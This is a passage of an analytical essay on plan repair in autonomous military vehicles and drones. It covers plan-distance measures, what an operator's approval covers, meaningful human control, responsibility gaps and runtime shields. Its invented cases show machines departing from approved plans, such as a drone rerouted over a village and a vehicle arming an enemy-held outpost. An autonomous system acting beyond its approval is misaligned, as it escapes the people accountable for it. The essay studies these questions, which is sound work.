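The evidence on speed was mixed. SHOPFIXER repaired plans faster than it could make new ones. LPG also repaired faster than it replanned on the order-filling problems, but on 17 of the 20 rover problems repair and replanning each took about 0.02 seconds. On the last and hardest rover problem, repair took 0.05 seconds and replanning 0.04. Goldman and colleagues attributed this to the test problems, which LPG solved too quickly for any difference to show. A small mission may be just as easy to plan, in which case the main reason to choose repair is to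 keep the plan familiar rather than to save time.

Repair can change more of a plan than necessary. When SHOPFIXER repairs a task, it discards the detailed plans for later tasks in the same branch, even if they would still have worked. According to *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, no earlier planning program could guarantee finding the plan closest to the original, and the paper presents a method that can.

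That guarantee is only as useful as the measure it relies on. Suppose the drone's goal is to destroy either of two radars, and a new air-defence system now covers the planned approach to site A. The drone could still reach site A through six new waypoints, which is a distance of 12 from the approved plan, or keep its waypoints and attack site B, which is a distance of 2. A program that found the closest plan would change the target. Plan repair can therefore make an operator's position worse if the software minimises the wrong measure. This problem is still relevant, since *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) starts from the 2006 finding on stability and lists military operations among the uses for plan repair.

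### Adding order and outcome

The sum also does not depend on the order of actions. If the approved plan is to photograph the radar and then attack it, attacking first and photographing afterwards has a distance of 0, even though the photograph can no longer confirm the target.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, proposed a measure that includes both the order of the actions and the state of the world at the end. For the actions, they find the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both plans, count everything left over, and divide by the total number of actions in the two plans. In the example with the photograph, one action matches and one is left over in each plan, so the result is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. For the outcome, they list the facts that could be true at the end, count those that differ, and divide by the length of the list. They combine the two in one score:

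proximity = 1 − (w × difference in actions) − ((1 − w) × difference in outcome)

Two identical plans score 1. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the suggested default is 0.5.

For the ten-action plan, the formula still wrongly ranks the drone that attacked the wrong radar as closer to the approved plan than the one that took another route to the right radar. The six new waypoints produce a difference in actions of 12 out of 20, or 0.6, and no difference in outcome, so the proximity is 0.7. Attacking site B instead of site A produces a difference in actions of 0.1. Suppose the software tracks ten facts about the outcome and two of them change, because the radar at A survives and the one at B does not. The difference in outcome is then 0.2 and the proximity is 0.85.

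Lowering w to below about 0.29 would correct the ranking. But if the designers then added 90 more facts, such as battery level and camera settings, the change of target would affect only 2 facts in 100, and w would have to be below about 0.04. Patrón and Birch meant their score for comparing planning programs, where all the plans come from the same model, and it may work well for that. But if it were used to warn an operator, the score would depend on how many irrelevant facts the designers had included.

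### Keeping the commitments that others rely on

Talamadupula and colleagues argue that similarity to the old plan is often the wrong goal. In their example, someone flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles has arranged to meet a friend at the airport during a long stopover in Las Vegas, and then a cheaper fare appears. The traveller is committed to the friend but not to the original flights, so any new itinerary that includes the meeting keeps the commitment, however little it resembles the old one. Two of the paper's four authors, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati, had set out this view of replanning in 2005.

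In their model, a plan creates constraints, such as appointments, deadlines and money already spent. The software has to find a plan that reaches the goals from the present situation and respects these constraints as far as it can. Each constraint carries a reward for keeping it, a penalty for breaking it, or both, because the new situation may make some of them impossible to keep. Similarity to the old plan can be one of the constraints. It is worth including because, as Talamadupula and colleagues point out, a human controller has to check a changed plan, and this takes more effort the more the plan has changed.

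This matters when another unit is relying on a vehicle's arrival time. Suppose soldiers carrying a casualty expect to meet a ground vehicle at a handover point at 14:20, but floodwater covers part of the vehicle's route. One repair replaces a single waypoint with a slow crossing nearby, and the vehicle arrives at 14:45. Another replaces six waypoints, and the vehicle arrives at 14:20. The slow crossing scores 2 by the count of actions and the new route scores 12, so a program that minimised changed actions would choose the slow crossing and leave the soldiers waiting in the open for 25 minutes.

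If missing the rendezvous adds a penalty of 50 and each point of distance still adds 1, the slow crossing has a total penalty of 52 and the new route's total stays at 12, so the software takes the new route. The software can also use the commitment to decide which departure to report. The soldiers do not need to know about the six waypoints, but they would need to know about a 25-minute delay.

The method only works if someone has entered the rendezvous, and people often rely on a plan without telling whoever made it. Someone also has to choose the penalties, and Talamadupula and colleagues acknowledge that their test results depended on the values they used, which for a normal goal were a reward of 500 and a penalty of 1,000. The tests were preliminary, and the planning program performed poorly as the number of commitments grew. They were still collecting results from an experiment comparing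 preserving commitments directly with preserving actions. Their case therefore rests mainly on the argument, which is strong.

*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) reports further experiments, on vehicles and other agents that can communicate only when they first make their plans. Because an agent can't know who is relying on it, the method tries to reuse the resources in the old plan. It compares each new action with the most similar action in the old plan, giving full credit for the same object and half credit for a different object of the same type.

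In one of their examples, a delivery agent has announced that it will leave a van in a certain city, and a second agent plans to drive that van to a village. The first agent loses its driver and finds that the van is in the wrong place. It can fetch the van with another driver, which changes the plan by a distance of 14, counted in changed actions, or deliver its package by truck, for a distance of 10. Repair for stability therefore results in using the truck. But trucks can't use the road to the village, so the second agent has to fetch the van and loses 368 units of time.

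Babli and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials with two agents, 20 trials in each of three settings. In every trial, the first agent's plan failed, and the researchers recorded the average time the second agent then lost, in the simulation's units.

| Setting | Planning afresh | Repair for stability | Repair that reuses resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 416 | 746 | 95 |
| Planetary rovers | 14 | 16 | 2 |
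| Robots and locked doors | 333 | 333 | 0 |

In package delivery, keeping the old actions was worse for the second agent than ignoring the old plan. The first agent lost 134 units on average when it reused resources, compared with 35 when it planned afresh. The trials used settings designed to make the agents interfere with each other and a different planning program for each method, so some of the gap may come from the programs. They still provide good evidence that a plan with few changed actions can cause a lot of trouble for others.

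Despite its name, their measure of commitment would not help the soldiers at the handover point. It compares objects and ignores times, so a vehicle that did everything in its plan an hour late would get a perfect score. Babli and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives the same score to driving from one city to another and to driving back.

### Whether one number could trigger an alarm

A single score would be convenient, because an operator with a dozen vehicles can't study five measures for each, and software needs some way to rank possible repairs. But ranking repairs is easier than deciding when to alert someone, because the software has to choose a repair anyway.

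An alarm that goes off when the distance in actions reaches 5 will catch the drone's new waypoints but miss its new target. To catch the new target, the threshold has to be 2 or lower, and then a single replaced waypoint will also set off the alarm. An operator who gets an alert for every replaced waypoint will soon stop reading the alerts.

Weights help up to a point. Suppose each added or dropped waypoint counts as 1, a changed target counts as 50, and the alarm goes off at 50. A new target now triggers the alarm, but so does a long, harmless detour that drops 25 waypoints and adds 25 others. Counting a changed target as 10,000 and raising the threshold to match would prevent that false alarm, but then no realistic change of route could trigger one. The weights would in effect be a separate rule for alerting the operator when the target changes, and it would be clearer to write that rule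 directly.

Adding rewards to the score creates another problem, because a gain on one measure can cancel a loss on another. A vehicle that reaches its destination early might score well despite crossing a restricted area on the way.

The 5% limit in the fictional evacuation avoided these problems because it applied only to travel time. It was easy to understand and check, but if the detour had been quick, it would have stayed within the limit despite its higher risk of breakdown.

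Even for one measure, the right threshold depends on who is affected. A ten-minute delay might make no difference at a supply depot but endanger soldiers waiting under drone surveillance. Babli and colleagues don't set a limit on delay, but suggest estimating one from past cases or by simulating another agent that relies on the plan. Where a commander already knows who is waiting, setting a separate limit for each rendezvous would be simpler.

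## What the operator's approval certifies

Software can measure how far a vehicle has departed from the approved plan, but the size of a departure doesn't show whether the vehicle had permission to make it. That depends on what the operator agreed to. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The operator approved only what the preview showed.
2. The vehicle did something else.
3. Therefore, what the vehicle did was unapproved.

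If this is right, every departure is unauthorised, down to a swerve around a pothole.

### Testing the sceptic's argument

An operator approves more than the preview shows. No preview shows every turn of the wheels, so if approval covered only what was shown, the operator would have approved almost nothing that a moving vehicle does. The sceptic could say instead that approval covers the plan at the level of detail on the display, so a small swerve isn't a departure from it. But operators also approve things that aren't on the display. In the fictional evacuation, the commander picked a route and gave a spoken order about delays, and the vehicle's permission depended on both.

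An approval may also be invalid if the preview was misleading or incomplete. In an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) compares a commander's approval with a patient's consent to treatment, which may not be valid if the patient received misleading or insufficient information. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information likewise cannot be morally responsible for agreeing. For example, if a preview gave a low risk of detection because someone had left a known enemy radar off the map, the approval would be in doubt even if the vehicle followed its route exactly.

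Whether the vehicle "did something else" depends, as with a changed goal, on how broadly we describe what the operator approved. A vehicle that goes around a tree and rejoins the track has still driven "to the hospital by the northern track", but it hasn't followed a list of 200 coordinates. Planning software stores the coordinates, while most people looking at the map would think of the track. We can't tell from the vehicle's recorded path which description is right.

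The word "unapproved" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nobody approved this particular action or that the vehicle had no permission for it. A soldier can dive for cover without specific approval because standing orders allow it. Vehicles could have similar permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each military system and attaching several legal instruments to it, including the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. Under such a scheme, another instrument might permit a change that the plan didn't show.

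A weaker version of the argument holds. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for robots, separates what a system can do from what it may do. A robot that can give patients their medication isn't automatically allowed to do so in a clinic. Likewise, a vehicle's ability to replan doesn't give it permission to replan. Anyone who defends a departure has to identify an approval that covers it, from the operator or someone above the operator.

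### Five things an approval might cover

The operator may have approved only the path, tasks and timings shown on the display. This interpretation makes compliance easy to check, and it suits people who have arranged their own movements around the plan.

The approval may instead cover the goal and constraints. The operator wants the casualty in hospital within an hour, without the vehicle entering a certain area. The approval then covers any plan that achieves this, including plans nobody has seen.

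A broader approval would cover every plan the software might produce within its approved limits, which are the bounds on area, time, risk, targets and tasks within which the vehicle may change its plan without asking. This differs from approving the goal and constraints, because software could stay within its area and time limits and still produce a useless plan, such as driving the casualty in circles for 59 minutes. The broader approval would cover that plan, but approval of the goal would not.

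The operator may also have approved the plan on the condition that the forecast's assumptions are true. A preview that gives a 10% chance of detection assumes certain enemy positions, and a preview of a delivery assumes that someone will be there to receive it. If an assumption is false, the operator's reason for approving the plan no longer holds.

Finally, the operator may have approved the system's fitness to adapt to certain kinds of change. Other people have usually done the testing, so the operator relies on their judgement. That judgement can go out of date even if the plan stays the same. *Law at the Speed of AI* would tie a weapon's legal review to the registered version of the system, so that a later change to the system would remove or narrow its permissions. *ARC* would require more evidence as a system's autonomy increases, because a highly autonomous system can do large-scale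 harm before anyone can step in.

### Four hard cases

Each of these answers seems reasonable until it meets a case that it handles badly. Consider four invented missions:

- A supply vehicle finds a fallen tree on its track and takes a 300-metre detour, which adds two minutes.
- A reconnaissance drone is due to fly over farmland. A new air-defence launcher appears, and the software picks a route out of its range that passes low over a village.
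- An unarmed scout drives ahead of a group of soldiers while an armed vehicle stays close to protect them. The scout's camera fails, and the software swaps the two vehicles' roles.
- A vehicle takes ammunition to an outpost. After it leaves, the soldiers there withdraw and the enemy moves in. The vehicle follows its plan exactly and delivers the ammunition on time.

The table shows whether the approval would cover what the vehicle did.

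| What the operator approved | Detour around tree | Route over village | Armed vehicle as scout | Delivery to lost outpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route shown | No | No | Only if the plan doesn't say which vehicle goes where | Yes |
| Goal and constraints | Yes, if within the time limit | Yes, unless someone listed the village | Yes, unless someone restricted the weapon | No, if the goal was to supply the soldiers |
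| Every plan within the software's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the limits allow swaps | Yes |
| Assumptions behind the forecast | Yes, if a clear track didn't matter to the decision | No | No | No |
| Fitness to adapt | Yes, after tests on blocked tracks | Only after tests of routes near civilians | Only after tests of this vehicle as a scout | Only if it can detect such a change |

The tree is a problem mainly for someone who thinks approval covers only the route. On that view, the vehicle would need its operator's permission to pass every large branch, which would be little better than having the operator steer. The example also shows that a failed assumption does not always matter. The forecast may have assumed a clear track, but few operators would have changed their answer over a two-minute difference. An assumption matters if its failure might have led the operator to reject the plan,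 or at least to review it again.

The village is a harder case because the drone can still complete its task and has broken no constraint. The approved route went nowhere near the village, so the operator had no reason to list it as a place to avoid. If the approval covered the goal and constraints, or anything the software produced, it covered flying over those houses. But the operator never considered the danger to the people below when the enemy tries to shoot the drone down.

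Approval that depends on the assumptions gives a better answer, since it lapsed when the launcher appeared. But the approval of the original route lapsed too, leaving the drone in the air with no approved plan and little time. Evidence of fitness does not help much either if the developers tested the drone's radar evasion over an empty range, because those tests would show that it can escape a launcher but not that it can choose sensibly what to fly over.

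When the armed vehicle replaces the scout, the team may still drive the same two routes at the same times, so a measure based only on paths and timings would show no departure. But the soldiers have lost their protection, and people at a farm who would have seen a small vehicle with a camera now see a weapon coming towards them. They might run or shoot. The change could also come from software the operator never dealt with, because Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine that splits up its mission and delegates the parts to other machines.

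One possible remedy is to require a planner to be more confident of its authority before it makes a more serious change. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes this for software agents, which would act alone inside a set boundary, ask when they reach it, and refuse or refer the matter to someone else beyond it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a change of route requires 90% confidence and moving a weapon requires 99%. A planner that is 95% confident would then make a detour by itself but ask before swapping the vehicles. This works only if someone has specified in the software that moving a weapon is serious. If the software's model of the mission contains only two vehicles and two tasks, it will treat the swap as trivial.

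The ammunition delivery matches the approved plan in actions, path and timing. If the operator approved the route, or whatever the software produced within its limits, then the operator approved arming the enemy, which is absurd. The delivery met the goal if the goal was to reach a map reference, but not if it was to supply the soldiers. The approval depended on the soldiers being there, so it lapsed when they left.

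Approval can therefore lapse even while the vehicle follows the plan. The sceptic misses this by starting with a vehicle that departs from it. Had the vehicle turned round, it would have departed from the approved plan and been right to do so. Approval can also lapse whether or not anyone knows. The operator may have heard about the withdrawal but have no radio link to the vehicle, or may not have heard at all. Whether the operator knew matters for blame, but either way the reason for the approval has gone.

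None of the five answers handles all four cases well alone, but a combination does better. In the combined answer, the operator approves a goal and constraints, as long as certain assumptions hold, for a system tested on the kind of change it may have to make. This allows the detour around the tree and rules out the delivery. It also gives grounds to object to the village route and the swap, but only if the relevant assumptions are on record, and an operator approving a flight over fields would rarely think to write down "no houses under the route".

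### Whether any material change ends the approval

On the strictest view, the operator's approval lapses with any material change to the plan, and the vehicle needs fresh approval for the new version. A change is material if it might have altered the operator's decision.

This position fits well with meaningful human control, the principle that humans should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions about lethal force. The campaign group Article 36 helped popularise the phrase, but definitions vary. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier surveys: operators have enough training and information to decide well, they can intervene in time, the system behaves predictably, and somebody is accountable from the system's design to its retirement. An operator who never hears about the village cannot decide well about it or intervene.

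The strongest argument for this position is that nobody could have weighed the village against the loss of the drone before the launcher appeared, because nobody knew there was a choice to make. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also points out that time passes between authorising an attack and carrying it out, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system specifically did. Requiring fresh approval prevents this, because the commander will have just approved the route over the village.

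The main objection is that a lapsed approval doesn't settle what the vehicle should do. A drone that circles while it waits for an answer may be in more danger than one that flies on, and if its link is down no answer will come. If vehicles had to wait for a new approval, an enemy could stop any of them by jamming the radio and blocking a road.

The strict position still depends on some approval given in advance. Its supporters could reply that after a material change the vehicle should fall back on something safe, such as turning for home, which would work for the drone if the way home is clear. But somebody has to approve that fallback before launch, and the approval has to remain valid after the change.

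Governments have been reluctant to commit to strict control. The U.S. directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon depends on constant human input. An officer could exercise judgement once, before launch. The United Nations group of experts on these weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is compatible with both views.

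### Whether adaptation is what the commander delegated

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They base this on mission command, the military practice of letting subordinates decide how to carry out a task. On this view, a commander who sends an autonomous vehicle has also delegated decisions about how to adapt. The approval still holds when the vehicle goes around the tree, because the commander approved it to handle such things.

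Military experience supports this position. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where the British nearly met disaster because they used a detailed phased plan instead of mission orders. She concludes that autonomous systems, like commanders, will need to be agile. It would make little sense to choose a vehicle because it can cope with a failed plan and then treat its first change of plan as a breach. The position also addresses the lost link, since a vehicle with delegated authority doesn't have to stop when the radio fails.

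Its main weakness is the comparison with a human subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues review an assessment by Bunker (2020), who answered "yes and no" on whether shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply to machines. They change all four answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They base this on the evacuation story, but a fictional vehicle can't be evidence that the answer has changed.

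The comparison also complicates responsibility. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on two ways to understand a robot's autonomy. If the robot is like a person who makes decisions, a gap in responsibility opens between it and its commander, much as it would between two people. But a vehicle can't fill that gap by answering for what it did, as a human subordinate can. A sergeant who takes a convoy through a village, for example, can explain the decision and face a court martial.

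On the other view, autonomy only means that the robot's behaviour depends on unpredictable sensor data and probabilistic reasoning. The robot is then a complicated tool, and the commander answers for using it. But a tool lacks the judgement that leads officers to give a sergeant so much freedom. Mission command for machines seems to work only if the robot is like a person when it receives authority and like a tool when something goes wrong.

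Hepworth and colleagues would reply that their position relies on training, testing and bounds, and that the human commander remains responsible throughout. That is a reasonable answer if commanders judge the vehicles accurately, but their own example shows how a commander could misjudge one. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data, and the soldiers come to believe that it is attached to him. A commander who makes this mistake may delegate tasks to the vehicle that it cannot do.

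### Whether a commander can consent in advance

Devitt argues that a commander can approve changes before the mission, for situations described in a document she calls an advance control directive. She models it on advance care directives, which emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. The patient decides while able to think clearly, and doctors follow the decision once the patient no longer can. A commander has a similar problem with a machine that acts too fast to follow, or so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention, such as an underwater vehicle on a long, quiet crossing.

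To prepare a directive, the commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They simulate fast situations in slow motion and slow ones sped up, so that a person can think through each decision. The commander then signs a document that describes the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions and parameters the commander authorises, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The document also divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander and sets out how to keep records. During the mission, the vehicle compares its sensor data with the situations in the directive and carries out the response set for each. It reports to the commander when communications return.

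Despite the shared title, Devitt's proposal differs from that of Hepworth and colleagues, whose vehicle works out its own response from the commander's intent. Devitt thinks orders for machines should be more analytical than orders for people, and should authorise many possible decisions across a wide range of scenarios. Her less controversial examples include robots sent into tunnels to find miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship and automated defence against cyberattacks. For weapons, she claims only that if their use is justified in a particular case, there should be a directive to explain why and to allow scrutiny.

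The strongest argument for a directive is that it moves the decision to a time when people can make it properly. A planning team that simulated a new launcher appearing along the drone's route would have found that the software sends the drone over the village. The commander could then have forbidden or accepted this, and investigators would later have a document to compare with what happened. The team might also have considered that the soldiers could leave the outpost, and instructed the drone to turn back unless somebody there confirmed their presence.

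Devitt herself raises the main objection, which is that there is ample evidence that advance care directives fail to affect outcomes that matter. She advises anyone planning to send machines into war to take this seriously. Choices near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and it is very hard to discuss what might happen in enough detail. The problem may well be worse in war, because the enemy will look for situations the planners missed.

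She replies that machines are easier to plan for, because designers can limit them to a few functions and because a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement or deviate from it. Limiting the functions is a good idea, but the rest of the reply is weak. A machine can fail to follow its instructions, as the Fire Scout did in 2010 when it didn't fly back to its airfield. More importantly, medical directives cause trouble not only when patients change their minds but also when situations arise that the document didn't foresee. In such a situation, a machine that cannot deviate would do exactly what the vehicle did at the lost outpost.

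The medical comparison is also limited because patients consent to what will happen to their own bodies, while a commander's directive mostly puts other people at risk. Devitt answers the objection that commanders face no physical danger by arguing that they still risk moral injury (lasting distress over what they have done or allowed) and legal responsibility. But the villagers have agreed to nothing, and the commander isn't consenting on their behalf, so it would be more accurate to say that the directive authorises the flight in advance.

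This position is still the most useful of the three for known risks, because it requires people to state what they are approving. A directive can't cover the whole mission, so it would also need a default instruction for the vehicle to follow when no other instruction applies.

### Who answers for a departure

Whether an operator permitted a departure does not determine whether they are responsible for it. An operator may be blameless when a well-tested vehicle does something terrible within sensible limits, and may be to blame for a departure they never approved if they sent out a vehicle they knew to be unreliable.

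Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they can't foresee or control what an autonomous machine does. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for some of what it does. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the worry is that neither the human nor the machine may be responsible for a killing.

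A departure seems to fit the argument well. In the village case, the operator can truthfully say that they approved a route over fields. The developers can truthfully say that they never chose the village, and that the software calculated the route from the operator's settings and the enemy's position.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides those who have responded to the gap into fatalists, who think it cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it, with various constructive proposals in between. In the military debate, several writers reject the claim that nobody has control. Himmelreich (2019) argues that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) places control at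 the moment of activation, when the commander could choose whether to start the machine and could foresee that it might make mistakes when acting by itself. Wood (2024) says that in almost all cases at least one person is obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows.

These replies show that operators bear some responsibility when a mission they approved goes wrong, but they are less convincing about how much. Anyone who sends out a drone that can replan should foresee that it might take a different route, but that is very different from foreseeing a low flight over a particular village. Devitt, following a standard account of moral responsibility, says that people are not responsible for a decision if they could not have foreseen the outcome. If that is right, Wood's "everything" goes too far. If a maintenance team loads faulty software the night before the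 flight and tells nobody, the operator still decided to launch, but most of the blame belongs to others.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This suits an approval that covers every plan the software might produce. Victims would have someone to hold accountable, and a general who had accepted this responsibility might ask harder questions before deployment. But accepting it wouldn't help the general understand the software, so it would do little to prevent harm unless those questions led to better tests.

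Responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little power over. They may be sane and well trained, but their role has shrunk so much that they no longer understand the situation or have any real ability to act. An operator whose name is on the approval, but who had only 20 seconds to approve a plan for a dozen vehicles, could easily be in that position.

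In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different in a way that justified a change of plans. On this account, sticking to a plan is therefore not a sign of control. The vehicle that delivered ammunition to the enemy fails the condition because its behaviour would have been the same whether or not the soldiers were there.

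The drone was responding to the people in the village only if it would have taken a different route or different precautions had the village been empty. Good results alone don't show that it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, a drone might avoid every village in its trials because they all lay in valleys where its radio worked badly. It would appear to be protecting civilians, but it might not avoid a village on a hill where its radio worked well.

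Under the condition, a system may track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its operator's. Suppose an operator approves a route that includes a hospital, and the drone turns away because the law puts the hospital off limits. The drone has departed from the approved plan but may still be under meaningful human control. The operator's approval is only one way people control a vehicle, and it can conflict with the others.

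Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

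When a vehicle replans out of radio contact, responsibility often traces back to the approval. Investigators can ask whether the operator knew that the software ignored houses when it chose routes. If the operator knew and launched near villages anyway, the operator is responsible. The same is probably true if the operator skipped a briefing that would have explained it. If the developers hid the fact or made it very hard to find out, responsibility traces back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult.

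There may be no one who meets the condition, though, if the understanding and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. The developers may understand that the planner ignores houses but assume that the operator is responsible for where the drone goes. The operator may accept that responsibility but believe that the software avoids houses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

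This is a problem for Hepworth and colleagues, who argue that there is always a chain of responsibility because people make the decisions that lead to deployment. People can make those decisions without any of them understanding what the machine will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar criticism of Roorda, who thought that following NATO's targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control. They cite a list of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could switch it off at once and how well the operators are trained. They doubt that commanders will be able to judge all of this just because a procedure requires it.

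Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, commanders can be criminally responsible for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs. Tracing suggests that investigators should also ask what the commander should have found out before approving the mission, although a court would still have to accept that failing to find it out is enough for liability.

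Good records would help with all of these questions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can make commanders more accountable by recording the information they considered and the options they rejected, and that such a record is evidence and doesn't absolve anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes recording the officer who approved a mission plan as the person who set its scope. That would show who approved which plan, but not whether the officer understood it. In the lost outpost case, the vehicle's log would show a normal delivery, so investigators would also need to know when the operator heard that the soldiers had left and whether there was any way to tell the vehicle.

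## Approving limits instead of a single route

An operator who expects the plan to change can approve limits on the vehicle's behaviour instead of one route. For a supply run, the limits might require the vehicle to stay west of a river, arrive between 14:00 and 14:30, keep its estimated risk of detection below 10%, and unload only if someone at the outpost confirms that the soldiers are still there. Onboard software can then change the route repeatedly within those limits without further approval.

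People may still disagree about whether approving the limits means approving everything the vehicle does within them. But engineers can sometimes prove that a vehicle will stay within its limits, whereas nobody can prove that it will follow a route that a tree might block.

A proof needs limits that a computer can check. "Keep a low profile" is too vague, but the 5% limit on extra travel time in the fictional evacuation is precise enough. The engineers also have to separate what the software controls from what it doesn't. Software can choose when a drone takes off, but not how long a truck spends in mud.

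### Flexible timing

Suppose a ground vehicle takes between 20 and 30 minutes to reach a valley, where it will need a relay drone overhead to keep its radio link. The drone must launch 5 to 10 minutes before the vehicle arrives. If it launches later, it won't be in position in time, and if it launches earlier, its battery won't last. The vehicle is out of contact on the way, so nobody at the launch site knows how the trip is going.

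The table shows how many minutes before the vehicle's arrival the drone would launch.

| Drone launches at | Vehicle takes 20 minutes | Vehicle takes 25 minutes | Vehicle takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Minute 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Minute 20 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No launch time works for all three trips. A 20-minute trip needs a launch by minute 15, and a 30-minute trip needs one no earlier than minute 20. Waiting doesn't help, because at minute 15 a fast trip and a slow one look the same from the launch site. But if the trip takes between 20 and 25 minutes, a launch at minute 15 always works, because the vehicle arrives 5 to 10 minutes later.

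Planning researchers call a plan dynamically controllable if it has a strategy that uses only what the system has already observed and meets every constraint, however long the uncertain steps take within their stated ranges. The plan with the 20 to 25 minute trip is dynamically controllable, but the one with the 20 to 30 minute trip is not.

A preview could easily hide the difference. If it were based on an average trip of 25 minutes and a launch at minute 17, it would show the drone leaving 8 minutes before the vehicle arrives. That is comfortably within the limits, so an operator would have no reason to reject it. But the drone would launch only 3 minutes before a fast vehicle arrives, and 13 minutes before a slow one does.

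The plan can still work if the vehicle sends a message when it crosses a bridge and the rest of the trip takes 12 to 16 minutes. If the drone launches 6 minutes after the message, it always launches 6 to 10 minutes before the vehicle arrives, even though the whole trip may take 20 to 30 minutes. The plan depends on the uncertainty left after the last message, which here is 4 minutes, less than the 5-minute launch window.

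This strategy fails if an enemy jams the message from the bridge, so an operator who approves it needs to know that it relies on the radio and what the drone will do if no message arrives.

The guarantee also covers only the range that somebody entered. If the software rejects the plan with a 20 to 30 minute trip, a planner in a hurry could change 30 to 25 and the software would accept the plan, even though the trip could still take 30 minutes. On a day when it took 28 minutes, the drone would launch 13 minutes ahead. It would be more honest to make a real change, such as fitting a larger battery that lets the drone launch up to 15 minutes ahead. A launch at minute 15 would then work for every trip in the original range.

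### Branching plans

Flexible timing deals with events that come early or late. A plan also needs branches if a bridge may be down or a sensor may fail, so that the operator can approve what the vehicle will do in each case. The fallen tree in the fictional evacuation needed only one branch, but the number of branches grows quickly as the plan covers more possible problems.

Suppose a track has ten places where something could block it, and the vehicle has one way around each. Each place doubles the number of routes, so there are 1,024 possible trips. An operator who spent a minute reviewing each trip would need about 17 hours.

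The operator could instead check the ten detours one at a time, which would take ten minutes. This works if each detour rejoins the track and has no effect on the others, but delays and energy use add up. If each detour adds 4 minutes and the vehicle has 30 minutes to spare, it can take any seven detours but not eight. The operator would find nothing wrong with any single detour and would approve all ten. A limit on the total delay prevents the vehicle from taking too many, and nobody has to check 1,024 trips.

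Developers face the same growth when they write the rules themselves. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the part of a self-driving car's software that makes local decisions, such as whether to enter a junction. A simple version can have fewer than five states, or distinct modes. Once developers add the awkward cases they meet in testing, it may need at least three interacting sets of rules, each with more than 20 states. That makes over 8,000 combinations, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call the result almost impossible to analyse or debug. An operator with only a few minutes would find it even harder to check.

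Branches suit a small number of foreseeable events with serious consequences, such as losing the radio link or finding the only bridge destroyed. For everything else, limits are more practical, but something has to enforce them.

### Software that corrects commands

A shield is a program that checks each command before it reaches the vehicle's controls and replaces any that would break a limit. Engineers call this runtime enforcement because it happens during the mission. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) includes a worked example for a surveillance drone.

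The drone flies between numbered waypoints on a map that includes tall buildings, a possible adversary's path and a restricted zone where flying may be dangerous. An operator gives general commands, planning software turns them into waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint on its way to the autopilot. It enforces six rules:

- The drone flies only between directly connected waypoints.
- It doesn't stay where radio communication is unreliable.
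- It leaves the restricted zone within two time steps.
- It doesn't visit a location on the adversary's path more than once in any three steps.
- If a ground sensor reports a possible target, it visits an assigned waypoint within seven steps.
- Once its battery is low, it reaches its landing site within ten steps.

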